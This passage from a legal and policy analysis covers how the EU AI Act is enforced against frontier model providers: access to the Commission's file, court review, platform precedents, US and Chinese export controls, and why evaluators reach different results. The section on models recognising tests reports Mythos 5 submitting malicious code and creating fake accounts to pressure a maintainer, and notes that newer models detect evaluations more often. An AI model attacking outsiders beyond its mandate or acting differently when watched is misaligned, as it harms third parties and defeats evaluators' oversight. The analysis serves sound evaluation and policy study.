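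The provider can see the Commission's file only after it receives the preliminary findings. It then gets the documents mentioned in those findings, with other people's business secrets removed. Outside lawyers, economists and technical experts named by the provider can usually see the full documents, but they may not share them with the provider. This could be a problem in a dispute about a model, because the engineers who built the model are often best able to spot a mistake in a test, and they would see only the redacted version.

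Neither group may see internal documents of the Commission or the scientific panel. The regulation does not specify whether these include the raw records of an evaluation, such as the model's answers to thousands of questions. If the preliminary findings cite those records, the provider should receive them. If they cite only a summary report, the provider may have to argue that it cannot defend itself without the underlying data. That argument would be a good one, since a success rate of 8 percent is hard to interpret without seeing what counted as a success.

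### How a case reaches the EU courts

All Commission decisions under the Act are open to review by the EU courts, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*. A company first brings an action for annulment before the General Court, normally within two months and ten days of learning of the decision. Either side can then appeal to the Court of Justice, but only on points of law. Requests under Article 93 should also be open to challenge, even though they are not called decisions, because EU courts look at whether an act has binding legal effects, whatever its name.

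In an annulment action, the judges decide whether the Commission's decision was lawful, without substituting their own view of how dangerous a model is. If they annul the decision, the Commission has to comply with the judgment, but it can often adopt a new decision with better reasons. The courts have "unlimited jurisdiction" over fines, so if a company appeals against a fine of €200 million, the courts could cancel it, reduce it to €50 million or raise it to €250 million.

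Going to court does not suspend the decision. The company must request a suspension separately and show that it has an arguable case and would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm. The judges then weigh its interests against the public interest. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, asked for a suspension after the Commission placed it under stricter rules in 2023. The General Court refused in February 2024 because the company had "failed to demonstrate the urgency", according to The Verge's *Tiktok interim measure rejected eu general court*.

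Amazon initially persuaded a judge to suspend its duty to publish a database of its advertisements, but the Court of Justice's vice-president reversed this in March 2024, giving more weight to the aims of the law than to Amazon's financial interests. Lost sales rarely count as irreparable harm unless they threaten a company's survival, so a large American developer would struggle to get a ban on one model suspended. It might more easily win suspension of an order to hand over the model's weights, since nobody can undo a disclosure.

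### Lessons from the platform cases

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) sets competition rules for "gatekeepers", large platforms that other businesses need in order to reach customers. The Digital Services Act (DSA) sets stricter rules for platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU. Under both laws the Commission designates companies or services, mostly on the basis of numerical thresholds, and several have gone to court:

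| Company | Law | General Court's ruling | Months from designation to ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | DMA | Dismissed, July 2024 | 10 |
| Zalando | DSA | Dismissed, September 2025 | 28 |
| Amazon | DSA | Dismissed, November 2025 | 31 |
| Meta | DMA | Annulled for Marketplace, upheld for Messenger, June 2026 | 33 |
| Apple | DMA | Dismissed, July 2026 | 34 |

ByteDance's case is the closest to a dispute over the compute threshold. A company that meets the DMA's thresholds is presumed to be a gatekeeper, but can present "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that it is an exception. Article 52 of the AI Act uses almost the same wording. The General Court of the European Union's *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-1077/23* (2024) records that ByteDance did not dispute the numbers, including TikTok's 125 million EU users in 2022. ByteDance argued that it was still a challenger to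 Facebook and Instagram, and that most of its market value came from its business in China.

The judges rejected both arguments. According to *Digital Markets Act* (2024), a press release on the case from the Court of Justice of the European Union, they accepted that ByteDance's global value, together with TikTok's many European users, reflected the company's financial capacity. They also found that the Commission had made some errors, but none that made its decision unlawful. A developer that finds a mistake in the Commission's analysis of its model would therefore also have to show that the mistake could have changed the result.

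ByteDance appealed in September 2024. At a hearing before 15 judges in May 2026, its lawyer argued that 70 to 80 percent of TikTok's users also used other platforms (Foo, 2026, *TikTok challenges EU 'gatekeeper' status at Europe's top court*). On 15 October one of the Court's advocates general, who give independent advice before a judgment, proposed dismissing the appeal. No final ruling had been reported by early December.

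If the Court adopted the advocate general's opinion and applied it to the AI Act, AI developers would find it hard to rebut the presumption. Their arguments would have to be "genuinely compelling, with no easily identifiable weaknesses", according to Schrepel (2026), in *The DMA's first opinion, and the case law it walked past*. Schrepel, a competition law scholar, objects that this reverses the field's usual burden of proof. He also reports the advocate general's view that a company must submit all its evidence with its notification. A platform can manage this because it already knows how many users it has, but an AI developer must notify the Commission before its model exists and so could have only forecasts to submit.

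Zalando, a German online fashion shop, lost its challenge to its designation under the DSA because it could not show which of its 83 million users had seen offers from outside sellers, the only offers that counted. Zalando said that only about 30 million people a month had seen them, but the Commission was allowed to count all 83 million users, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Zalando's appeal against the designation* (2025). The Commission could try the same argument against a developer that had poor records of its training compute or could not tell its EU business customers from the others. This argument would work less well for an open-weight model, whose developer cannot count all its users.

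Amazon challenged the threshold itself, arguing that the DSA's rules for large platforms violated fundamental rights such as the freedom to conduct a business. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *DSA* (2025), the judges agreed that the rules interfered with that freedom but held that legislators had broad discretion to decide that platforms with more than 45 million users could pose systemic risks. A developer that called the 10^25 FLOP threshold arbitrary would probably get a similar answer. Its argument would be somewhat stronger if the Commission left the threshold unchanged for years despite its duty to keep it up to date.

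Zalando said on the day it lost that it would appeal, according to Brandstätter's *Zalando to appeal court judgement on EU digital service law categorization* (2025). Amazon also said it intended to appeal, according to AFP's *EU court confirms Amazon subject to bloc's digital rules* (2025). There is no sign that the Court of Justice had ruled on either case by early December 2026.

Meta's partial victory may be more useful to AI developers than any of these defeats. On 31 July 2023, five weeks before the Commission's decision, Meta limited how many items each user could list on Facebook Marketplace. This removed the criterion the Commission had used to identify business users. The judges annulled Marketplace's designation because the Commission had relied on data from the previous three years and had not properly analysed the change, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's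 *Digital Markets Act* (2026). They held that a decision must rest on the facts at the time it is made.

AI models change far more often than online marketplaces. If the Commission tested a model in March, the developer added safeguards in July, and the Commission restricted the model in September, it would have to explain why the March results still mattered despite the new safeguards. Meta's victory had little practical effect, however, because the Commission had already removed Marketplace's status a year earlier, as Desmarais and Hajdari (2026) noted.

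In Apple's case, the judges agreed that the versions of the App Store for different devices formed a single service because they had the same purpose, according to Xinhua's *EU court upholds decision designating Apple as gatekeeper under Digital Markets Act* (2026). The Commission similarly treats all versions from one pre-training run as a single model, but it does so because of their common origin rather than their purpose, so the ruling gives that approach only limited support.

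Competitors can also sue. The browser maker Opera challenged the Commission's decision not to designate Microsoft's Edge, and the General Court accepted its right to sue. Opera lost because the Commission had been entitled to rely on Edge's low usage compared with other browsers, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2026). If the Commission agreed that an American model above the threshold posed no systemic risk, a rival such as Mistral might try to challenge that decision. Mistral would first have to show that the decision affected it directly and individually.

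### Disputes about what a model can do

The platform cases are a good guide to disputes over the compute threshold, where the provider usually supplies the number itself. They are a weaker guide to disputes over a designation under Annex XIII or a measure based on an evaluation, because the Commission has no presumption to rely on there and the parties would argue about whether it had measured the model's abilities correctly. The judges in the platform cases did not have to decide whether a test had been too easy, or whether a model that failed it might have succeeded with better tools.

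EU judges generally give the Commission some discretion in complex technical assessments, but they check whether its evidence is accurate, complete and sufficient to support its conclusion. A developer is therefore more likely to succeed by showing that the Commission ignored a relevant test than by asking the court to prefer the developer's experts. The Commission can best prepare for review by recording in detail which version of the model it tested, how it tested it and why it rejected the developer's objections.

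Slow court proceedings favour the Commission in most of these disputes. ByteDance dropped some of its arguments to use a fast-track procedure and got its judgment eight months after it sued. The other cases in the table took more than two years from designation to ruling. If a developer received a restriction in January 2027 and waited as long as Amazon did, it would get its first judgment in August 2029, when few customers would still want the model.

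A fine is different because the money still matters years later. The social network X is challenging a €120 million fine under the DSA. The US government has announced that it will join the case on X's side, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*. An American AI developer contesting a fine could hope for the same support.

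## When the home government controls access to the model

Besides supporting an American developer in court, the US government can restrict access to its models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, and the company switched them off worldwide. The order ended a month before the European Commission gained its enforcement powers. If it had lasted into August, the Commission could have demanded access that US law prohibited Anthropic from giving.

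### Negotiations before the order

When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, it shared the model mainly with American companies and agencies. The UK's AI Security Institute could also test it, according to Heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos*, but no EU body could. Until 2 August, the AI Office could engage with providers only informally, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains.

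In May, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups wrote to Henna Virkkunen, calling for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to get access, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. Lucilla Sioli, the AI Office's director, told a parliamentary committee on 6 May that talks with Anthropic had not yet led to access, according to LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. She said the Office's analysis had found significant capabilities, presumably based on what Anthropic had published. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said the Commission would ensure it got access if it needed it once the enforcement powers began in August.

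OpenAI moved faster than Anthropic. Around 11 May, George Osborne, a former British finance minister who led OpenAI's talks with the EU, offered the Commission access to a new model that could find and exploit software flaws. Regnier welcomed the offer. He said the Commission had held only four or five meetings with Anthropic and had not reached the same stage, Digital Look reported. ENISA later received a model called GPT-5.6-Cyber, according to *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026).

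Anthropic made its own offer after Commission officials visited San Francisco at the end of May. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June that the company would let ENISA join Project Glasswing, its programme for selected organisations. The two sides still had to agree on how to keep the model secure once Europeans had access to it, according to Pisonero Hernández's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. Heise, citing the Financial Times, noted that they were also negotiating how much access Anthropic would have to EU computer systems while European officials used the model. An ENISA official confirmed that the agency could not yet use Mythos, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*.

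### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was meant for the general public, while Mythos 5 has fewer and was meant only for trusted partners. The US government learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards and sent Anthropic its order on 12 June.

Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The letter required it to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. The company argued that the weakness was narrow and did not justify recalling a product that hundreds of millions of people could use, but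 it complied. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had threatened civil and criminal penalties if it did not, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*.

European officials then raised the matter with the White House, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). There is no public sign that the talks won the EU an exemption. The British government also asked for one, and the White House replied that there was "zero chance".

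### How the restrictions ended

In a letter on 26 June, Lutnick partly relaxed the controls on Mythos 5. The letter, quoted in Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026), let Anthropic share the model without a licence with organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees, and its own foreign employees. Every organisation on the list was American, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The change therefore let a French engineer at a listed company use Mythos 5, but not a French official at ENISA.

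The legal restrictions on both models ended four days later, on 30 June, when Lutnick announced that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, had withdrawn them after reassessing the risk that the models would fall into the wrong hands, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. He reserved the right to reinstate the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments.

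Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the company had trained a new filter to block the reported technique and that researchers from the American institute CAISI had tested the safeguards. Anthropic also promised to give US government partners expanded early access to models that advanced the frontier in areas relevant to national security, assign staff to help the evaluators, and provide computing power for government research, but it made no comparable promise to the EU.

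Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July, but Mythos 5 returned only for a set of US organisations that the government had approved. Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government to extend access to other partners, including foreign ones. Although export law no longer prevented wider access, the US government still influenced who could use Mythos 5.

On the same day, the Commission confirmed that Anthropic's offer to ENISA had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). This contradicts The Next Web, which had listed ENISA among the organisations that the June order cut off, and CEPS, which had counted it as a participant in Project Glasswing, but the Commission was in a better position to know. ENISA's invitation is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic had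 already supplied Mythos in the EU, which matters for whether the AI Act applied to the model before its release.

### ENISA's access in September

Regnier confirmed on 10 September that ENISA had access to Mythos 5 and was testing it, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). That was more than three months after Anthropic's offer. ENISA had also received GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September. The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, because a model on general release is easier to share than one its developer considers too dangerous for the public.

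ENISA may use Mythos 5 only for defence and did not get the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. The Next Web reported that neither the Commission nor Anthropic had said which configuration ENISA was testing. If the agency received a version with extra safeguards, a failed cyberattack in testing might show only that the safeguards worked.

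Techzine, citing Bloomberg, attributes the delay to the export order and to months of argument over the nature and scope of access. The order lasted only 18 days, so it cannot explain most of the delay. Anthropic's continuing coordination with Washington may explain more of it, but nobody has published a US approval for ENISA, and it is unclear whether Anthropic sought one.

The Commission and Anthropic negotiated the access for ENISA's tests, and Anthropic could have refused it. The Commission attributed the access to "constructive engagement" with Anthropic, and no public source indicates that it ever issued a decision under Article 92. Anthropic may have been more willing to settle because it knew the Commission could issue one after 2 August, but the Commission has not said whether this was so. The Next Web called the tests one of the first clear examples of the system the AI Act was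 designed to create and cited Article 55 as their legal basis, but that article contains the providers' own duties.

The European Commission is trying to make such negotiations more predictable. *Commission presents EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published a week after the export order ended, promises a "blueprint" to help European organisations get access to advanced models for cybersecurity. The Commission also plans a secure testing platform and an EU evaluation capacity that should start work in 2027. These would help with the security questions that held up the talks in June. The announcement does not mention foreign export controls, and neither a blueprint nor a testing platform could lift them.

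### How a letter can create an export ban

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The requirement takes effect at once. Most export controls, by contrast, are published rules that apply to everyone who sells a certain product. The department has regularly used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. This letter covered every foreigner in the world, which was unprecedented.

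According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick based the licence requirement on a law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and on a rule against exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm thought the concern about those services had a factual basis, given what the models could reportedly do, but found no precedent for using it to require a licence for people in every other country.

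The department also had to treat the use of a model over the internet as an export. Anthropic's customers send questions to its computers and receive answers, but the model's parameters never leave those computers. BIS had said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely in this way is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the agency power over remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers thought the agency did not yet have that power.

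An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its powers. Now that the controls are gone, the court may see no reason to decide the case, and the government could quickly issue another order on the same legal theory. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and had not needed to.

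### When EU law requires what US law forbids

If the US government issued the same order again and the Commission then demanded access to Mythos under Article 92, Anthropic would need a US licence before it could give an evaluator in Brussels access to the model. It would still need one if the evaluator travelled to San Francisco, because US export law treats giving a foreign national access to controlled technology inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's country.

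The Commission could try appointing an American expert living in the United States, because the letter was aimed at foreign nationals. But working for a foreign authority and sending it the results might itself require a licence. Requests for documents under Article 91 would be less affected, because the order concerned the models and access to them. A company would still want to check whether detailed descriptions of how a model works also counted as controlled technology.

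A complete ban like the one in June is less likely to cause a conflict for the Commission than the arrangement that followed, because a ban also keeps the model away from European customers. Under the later arrangement, Fable 5 was on sale in Europe, but Mythos 5 was available only to approved Americans. The Commission could test Fable 5 like any customer, but the safeguards would often prevent it from seeing what the underlying model could do. To see that, it would need something like Mythos 5, the version Washington was most likely to restrict.

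The simplest solution would be an agreement between the two governments. The Commerce Department exempted named organisations on 26 June and could exempt the AI Office in the same way. In return, the Commission could accept conditions such as testing only on the company's own computers and restricting which officials see the results. But an American government that objected to European regulation of American companies might not want to make that regulation easier.

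### Whether the Commission could fine a company for obeying its government

The AI Act contains no exception for a provider whose own government forbids it to give the Commission access to its model. Article 101 allows fines for intentionally or negligently refusing access and contains no reference to foreign law. Under the Act as written, the Commission could therefore fine a company for obeying a US government order to withhold access.

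A company would have difficulty arguing that it had not acted intentionally, because it would have known about the Commission's decision and chosen to follow the American order instead. It would do better to argue that it had no real choice. In competition cases, the EU courts have accepted that a company is not responsible for conduct that national law required. But those cases concerned the laws of EU member states, and the courts might not extend the defence to an American order that prevented the Commission from enforcing EU law.

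The Court of Justice considered a related question in 1988, in a case about wood pulp prices. American exporters argued that the EU should not punish them because US law allowed their cartel. The Court answered that US law did not require the cartel, so the companies could have obeyed both systems. An "is informed" letter would be different if the government refused a licence. The judgment does not settle that situation, but it suggests that judges would ask whether the company had any lawful way to comply.

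A company would therefore be in a much stronger position if it applied for a licence as soon as it received the Commission's decision. It could ask the Commission for more time, send its own test records in the meantime, and provide proof of the refusal if Washington denied the licence. The Commission could reasonably argue that the duty to remove obstacles to an evaluation includes applying for a licence, which would leave a company that never applied with little defence. Fines must be proportionate, so even if the courts rejected its defence, a company that had tried everything could expect a small fine or none.

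An informal request from Washington would be a poor excuse for denying the Commission access to a model. In June the US government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, and OpenAI agreed (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). A company in that position might have good reasons to cooperate with its government, but no law would prevent it from also giving the Commission access.

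The EU has dealt with conflicting foreign laws before. Its 1996 Blocking Statute forbids European companies to obey certain American sanctions, mainly against Cuba and Iran, but lets them ask the Commission for permission to comply if disobeying would seriously damage their interests. The statute does not list the US export law that Lutnick used. The AI Act has no similar procedure for requesting permission, so a developer cannot get an official answer on which government to obey before it risks a penalty from one of them.

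The Commission might prefer to restrict a model it could not examine rather than fine its developer. The Act does not let it assume that a model is dangerous just because the provider has refused access, so it would need other evidence of a risk or a breach. Either step could also have political consequences. President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion in July, The Next Web reported, and he would probably object more strongly if the EU penalized a company for obeying his own government.

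### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not using them through websites, apps or programming interfaces (APIs), according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). It exempts technology that developers have already made public through open-source releases or papers. The ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable.

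The Chinese draft is therefore narrower than the American order in the way that matters most for a basic evaluation. These are the likely effects on different kinds of access, if the model is one that the government restricts:

| What the Commission asks for | US order of June 2026 | China's draft of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the model through an API | Licence required | Not covered |
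| A copy of unpublished weights | Licence required | Licence probably required |
| Work on the provider's own computers at home | Licence required | Unclear |
| Unpublished source code | Unclear | Licence probably required |
| Weights already free to download | Not relevant to Anthropic's closed models | Exempt |

The draft would not affect GLM-5 or DeepSeek-V3, whose weights are already public. It could affect their successors, because a developer might need a licence before publishing new weights. Open-source exports would get a simplified procedure, but Beijing could still delay or stop a release.

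Closed Chinese models would be harder to examine. The Commission could send a model thousands of test questions through its API, which would be enough to measure how well it wrote code or answered questions about biology. But the Commission could not take a copy of the weights to remove the model's refusals unless the developer got a licence. An interface that showed the model's internal activity would be difficult to classify under the licensing rules, because it would reveal far more than an ordinary customer sees. The location of the computers could matter too. If Alibaba ran a restricted model for the Commission in one of its German data centres, that would look very much like deploying it overseas, whereas answering the same questions from a data centre in China would not.

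These rules may change before they become final. Until then, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). A developer that received an access decision now would have to tell the Chinese government before sending any listed technology to Brussels.

An older Chinese law may be a bigger obstacle to the Commission's requests for documents. Article 36 of the 2021 Data Security Law requires companies to get official approval before they give data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies. If Beijing counted the Commission as such a body, a developer could let it test a model through an API but would need permission to hand over training records or its own test results.

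## Why two evaluators can differ and what weight EU law gives a foreign finding

Even if the US government let the AI Office test a model that the American institute CAISI had already examined, the two bodies might reach different conclusions without either making a mistake. EU law does not oblige the Commission to accept CAISI's finding. But if the developer submits it as evidence, the Commission must address it, and the EU courts can annul a decision that ignores it or responds to it inadequately.

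### Different questions about one model

The Commission's remit goes beyond CAISI's focus on national security, so a model that is very good at defrauding pensioners could concern the Commission much more than it concerns CAISI.

CAISI and the Commission can also disagree about cyberattacks, which both study. CAISI often asks how far a model is ahead of or behind its competitors. The Commission has to ask whether the model could cause serious harm in the EU, which it could do without being the best on the market.

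In July 2026 CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. One test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). But Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. CAISI and UK AISI concluded that it was significantly below the frontier but could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if given initial access. The result would reassure an evaluator who wanted to know whether China had caught up, but not one responsible for protecting small businesses.

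Two evaluators can also get different results by chance when a test has only ten attempts. If Kimi K3's true success rate is 10 percent, another institute repeating the test would have a 35 percent chance of seeing no successes.

### Four estimates for DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI and UK AISI also tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model from April 2026, but did so separately. CAISI compared the model's results with those of leading American models, and also worked out what DeepSeek's own figures implied. UK AISI looked only at cyberattacks, in UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. These are the resulting estimates of how far the model was behind the leading ones:

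| Evaluator | Tests | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Benchmarks the company chose | About 2 months |
| UK AISI | 70 short cyber tasks | 5 months |
| UK AISI | The 32-step network attack | More than 7 months |
| CAISI | Nine benchmarks in five fields | About 8 months |

CAISI's estimate is better evidence of general ability than DeepSeek's own. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, and two of them used unpublished tasks, which DeepSeek is less likely to have trained on. UK AISI's figures are more useful to someone worried about hacking. They also suggest the model was better at short tasks than at long attacks, although UK AISI treats its simulated networks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

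CAISI combines its results with a statistical method from exam research:

p = σ(θ − δ)

Here p is the probability that a model solves a task, θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty, and σ is a function that converts the difference between θ and δ into a probability. On CAISI's published scale, 200 extra points roughly triple the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 13 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solved half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time.

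CAISI gives each of the five fields equal weight, so hacking counts for a fifth of the score. If a new model gained 400 points in hacking and none elsewhere, its overall score would rise by about 80 points. CAISI could accurately report modest overall progress in a model that had become far more dangerous in one respect, although readers of its separate cyber results would notice.

Results also depend on elicitation, the effort evaluators put into drawing out a model's abilities. UK AISI gave models five attempts at each short task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. It still thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models, because it did not tailor its methods to them. When DeepSeek V4 Pro refused a task, UK AISI asked again until it complied. An evaluator who counted each refusal as a failure would have reported a lower score.

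CAISI notes that its scores on one well-known programming benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators'. It thinks the likely reasons are its instructions to the model, the software that lets the model use tools, and its token limits.

Safeguards can make an even larger difference. In the Kimi K3 study, the two institutes switched off the American models' safeguards to measure the models' maximum capabilities. The public cannot use these versions. If the Commission tested the same models through an ordinary customer account, it could record many refusals where CAISI had recorded successful attacks.

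### What the joint tests found

The EU and the United States both belong to an international network of AI institutes that has studied these effects. In the network's third joint exercise, whose results it published in July 2025, the EU AI Office, UK AISI and Australia ran two sets of hacking tasks on two open models. The American institute was not listed as a participant. The evaluators began with the same settings, including ten attempts per task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and then changed settings to see how the results changed.

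UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* found that some test settings affected results much more than others. One model became less accurate as the evaluators raised its "temperature", which makes answers more random, but the other was largely unaffected. Doubling the token limit produced almost no additional successes, though UK AISI warned that this might not be true of more capable models.

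Faults in the test environment were a more serious problem. The models encountered them on 13 to 40 percent of the tasks they failed. Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 tasks and fails 60. If faults affected 40 percent of those failures, or 24 tasks, the model might have scored as high as 64 in a working environment. The real effect was probably smaller, because the models could still have solved those tasks in other ways.

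The network also tested whether AI models could grade the results. In one part of the exercise, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, two AI graders disagreed with human graders in about 23 and 28 percent of cases. For most languages, the AI graders were more lenient than the human graders. Two institutes could therefore report different safety scores from identical transcripts.

The European Commission acknowledged in *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) that small changes in the design of an evaluation can significantly affect its results. A developer's lawyers could quote that in court, but they would still have to show that a particular setting mattered for their client's model, since some of the changes in the exercise made hardly any difference.

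Common methods would reduce these disagreements. The network (current members listed in UK AISI, 2026) has published guidance on best practice. If the AI Office and CAISI both followed it, they could at least work out more easily why their results differed. They might still be testing different things, because the members have not settled how to evaluate a complete AI system as opposed to the model inside it, as UK AISI reported after the network's San Diego meeting.

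### Models that recognise a test

Evaluators can also disagree about how a model will behave, as distinct from what it can do. In July 2026, during a UK AISI hacking exercise, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an outsider's software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The attempt caused no harm, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute had deliberately given the model internet access and disabled some safety filters. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of the 43 runs.

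UK AISI researchers then built 100 simulated exercises to see whether other models would do the same. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs. The newer Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3 percent, and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 never did.

Anthropic may have made its newer models safer, but they also suspected a test much more often than Mythos 5, which raised the possibility in only 2 percent of runs. The researchers could not tell how much of the improvement came from better behaviour and how much from recognising the test. An institute that tested only Mythos 5.1 might clear it, while another with a more convincing simulation might find that it still attacked people.

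OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra presents the opposite problem. It tried to deliver malicious code in 32 percent of runs, but in 89 percent its reasoning included a statement that the tool results were fabricated. The rate of attempts might be lower if the model treated harm to real people as possible. An evaluator needs access to a model's reasoning to notice either problem, so the Commission has good reason to ask for more access than a customer account provides.

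Järviniemi and colleagues also found that interviewing a model can give a different result from watching it work. They recreated the original incident and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the target was a real person outside the exercise. When asked, Mythos 5 increasingly acknowledged that an attack would harm somebody and was not allowed, but it still attacked in every run they observed. Even after they added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs. An evaluator who relied on direct questions could have judged the model safe.

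### Foreign institutes under the AI Act

The AI Act does not require the Commission to defer to a foreign institute. Articles 92 and 93, on evaluations and measures, do not mention such institutes. The Commission could therefore evaluate a model that CAISI had already cleared and reach its own conclusion.

Article 39 lets the EU authorise foreign bodies to carry out conformity assessments of high-risk AI systems, in which an outside body checks a product against the Act's requirements before it goes on sale. The EU must have an agreement with the foreign body's country, and the body must meet equivalent requirements. General-purpose models do not go through this procedure, so even if the EU and the United States signed such an agreement, a favourable CAISI report would not bind the Commission on systemic risk.

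Article 78(5) allows the Commission and the member states to exchange confidential information with foreign regulators under an arrangement that protects it. The exchange is optional and gives the foreign regulator no say in the Commission's decision. It is unclear whether CAISI would count as a regulatory authority, since it tests models under voluntary agreements. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House finalised another voluntary framework in August 2026, for testing the hacking capabilities of American models.

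The Commission could also use Article 91 to ask the developer for CAISI's results. If the developer replies that its agreement with CAISI forbids sharing them, the easiest solution would be for CAISI to give permission.

A foreign report can also count against a provider. If CAISI found that a Chinese model was unusually good at cyberattacks, the Commission could treat the finding as a reason to examine the model, but it would need its own evaluation before requesting better safeguards.

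### Filing a foreign report as evidence

A provider can submit its home institute's report when it answers a request for information, takes part in a structured dialogue or responds to a planned measure. If the Commission is considering a fine, the provider can attach the report to its written reply, which it must submit by the deadline.

The European Commission requires evidence submitted with such a reply to be correct, complete and not misleading. A company that attached CAISI's favourable summary but left out an appendix recording several successful attacks could break this rule. A Chinese developer would also have to supply a faithful translation of any report written in Chinese.

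The provider may struggle to get CAISI's help in answering the Commission's case. The provider can use documents from the Commission's file only in that case and in related proceedings under the Act. Outside experts may see unredacted documents only if they work for "undertakings", which in EU law are bodies engaged in economic activity. A government scientist at CAISI might not qualify, so the provider might have to hire a private laboratory to compare the two sets of tests.

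EU judges also review a decision on the facts as they stood when it was made, as they did in Meta's case. If CAISI published a favourable report six months after a restriction, the provider could ask the Commission to reconsider but would have trouble using the report to get the original decision annulled. In a dispute about a fine, the judges have more freedom to consider later evidence.

The EU courts give government reports no special status. They assess evidence mainly by its reliability, considering who wrote a document, for whom and in what circumstances. The Commission could point out that CAISI's mandate includes resisting burdensome foreign regulation, and that CAISI (2026) has promised to "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the international network. That would justify reading CAISI's report critically, but would hardly justify ignoring a well-designed test.

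The Court of Justice held in 1991, in a case brought by the Technical University of Munich, that EU institutions must examine all the relevant aspects of a case carefully and impartially. The Commission would have to address any part of CAISI's report that could change the result, though not every sentence. For example, it would have to address a test in which the model repeatedly failed to carry out an attack that the Commission thought the model was capable of.

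### Pfizer and competing scientific opinions

The leading case on conflicting scientific advice is about antibiotics in animal feed. In December 1998 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers gave animals to make them grow faster. The Council feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass that resistance to bacteria in people. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition had examined the evidence from Denmark, which had already banned the drug, and found no immediate risk to public health there.

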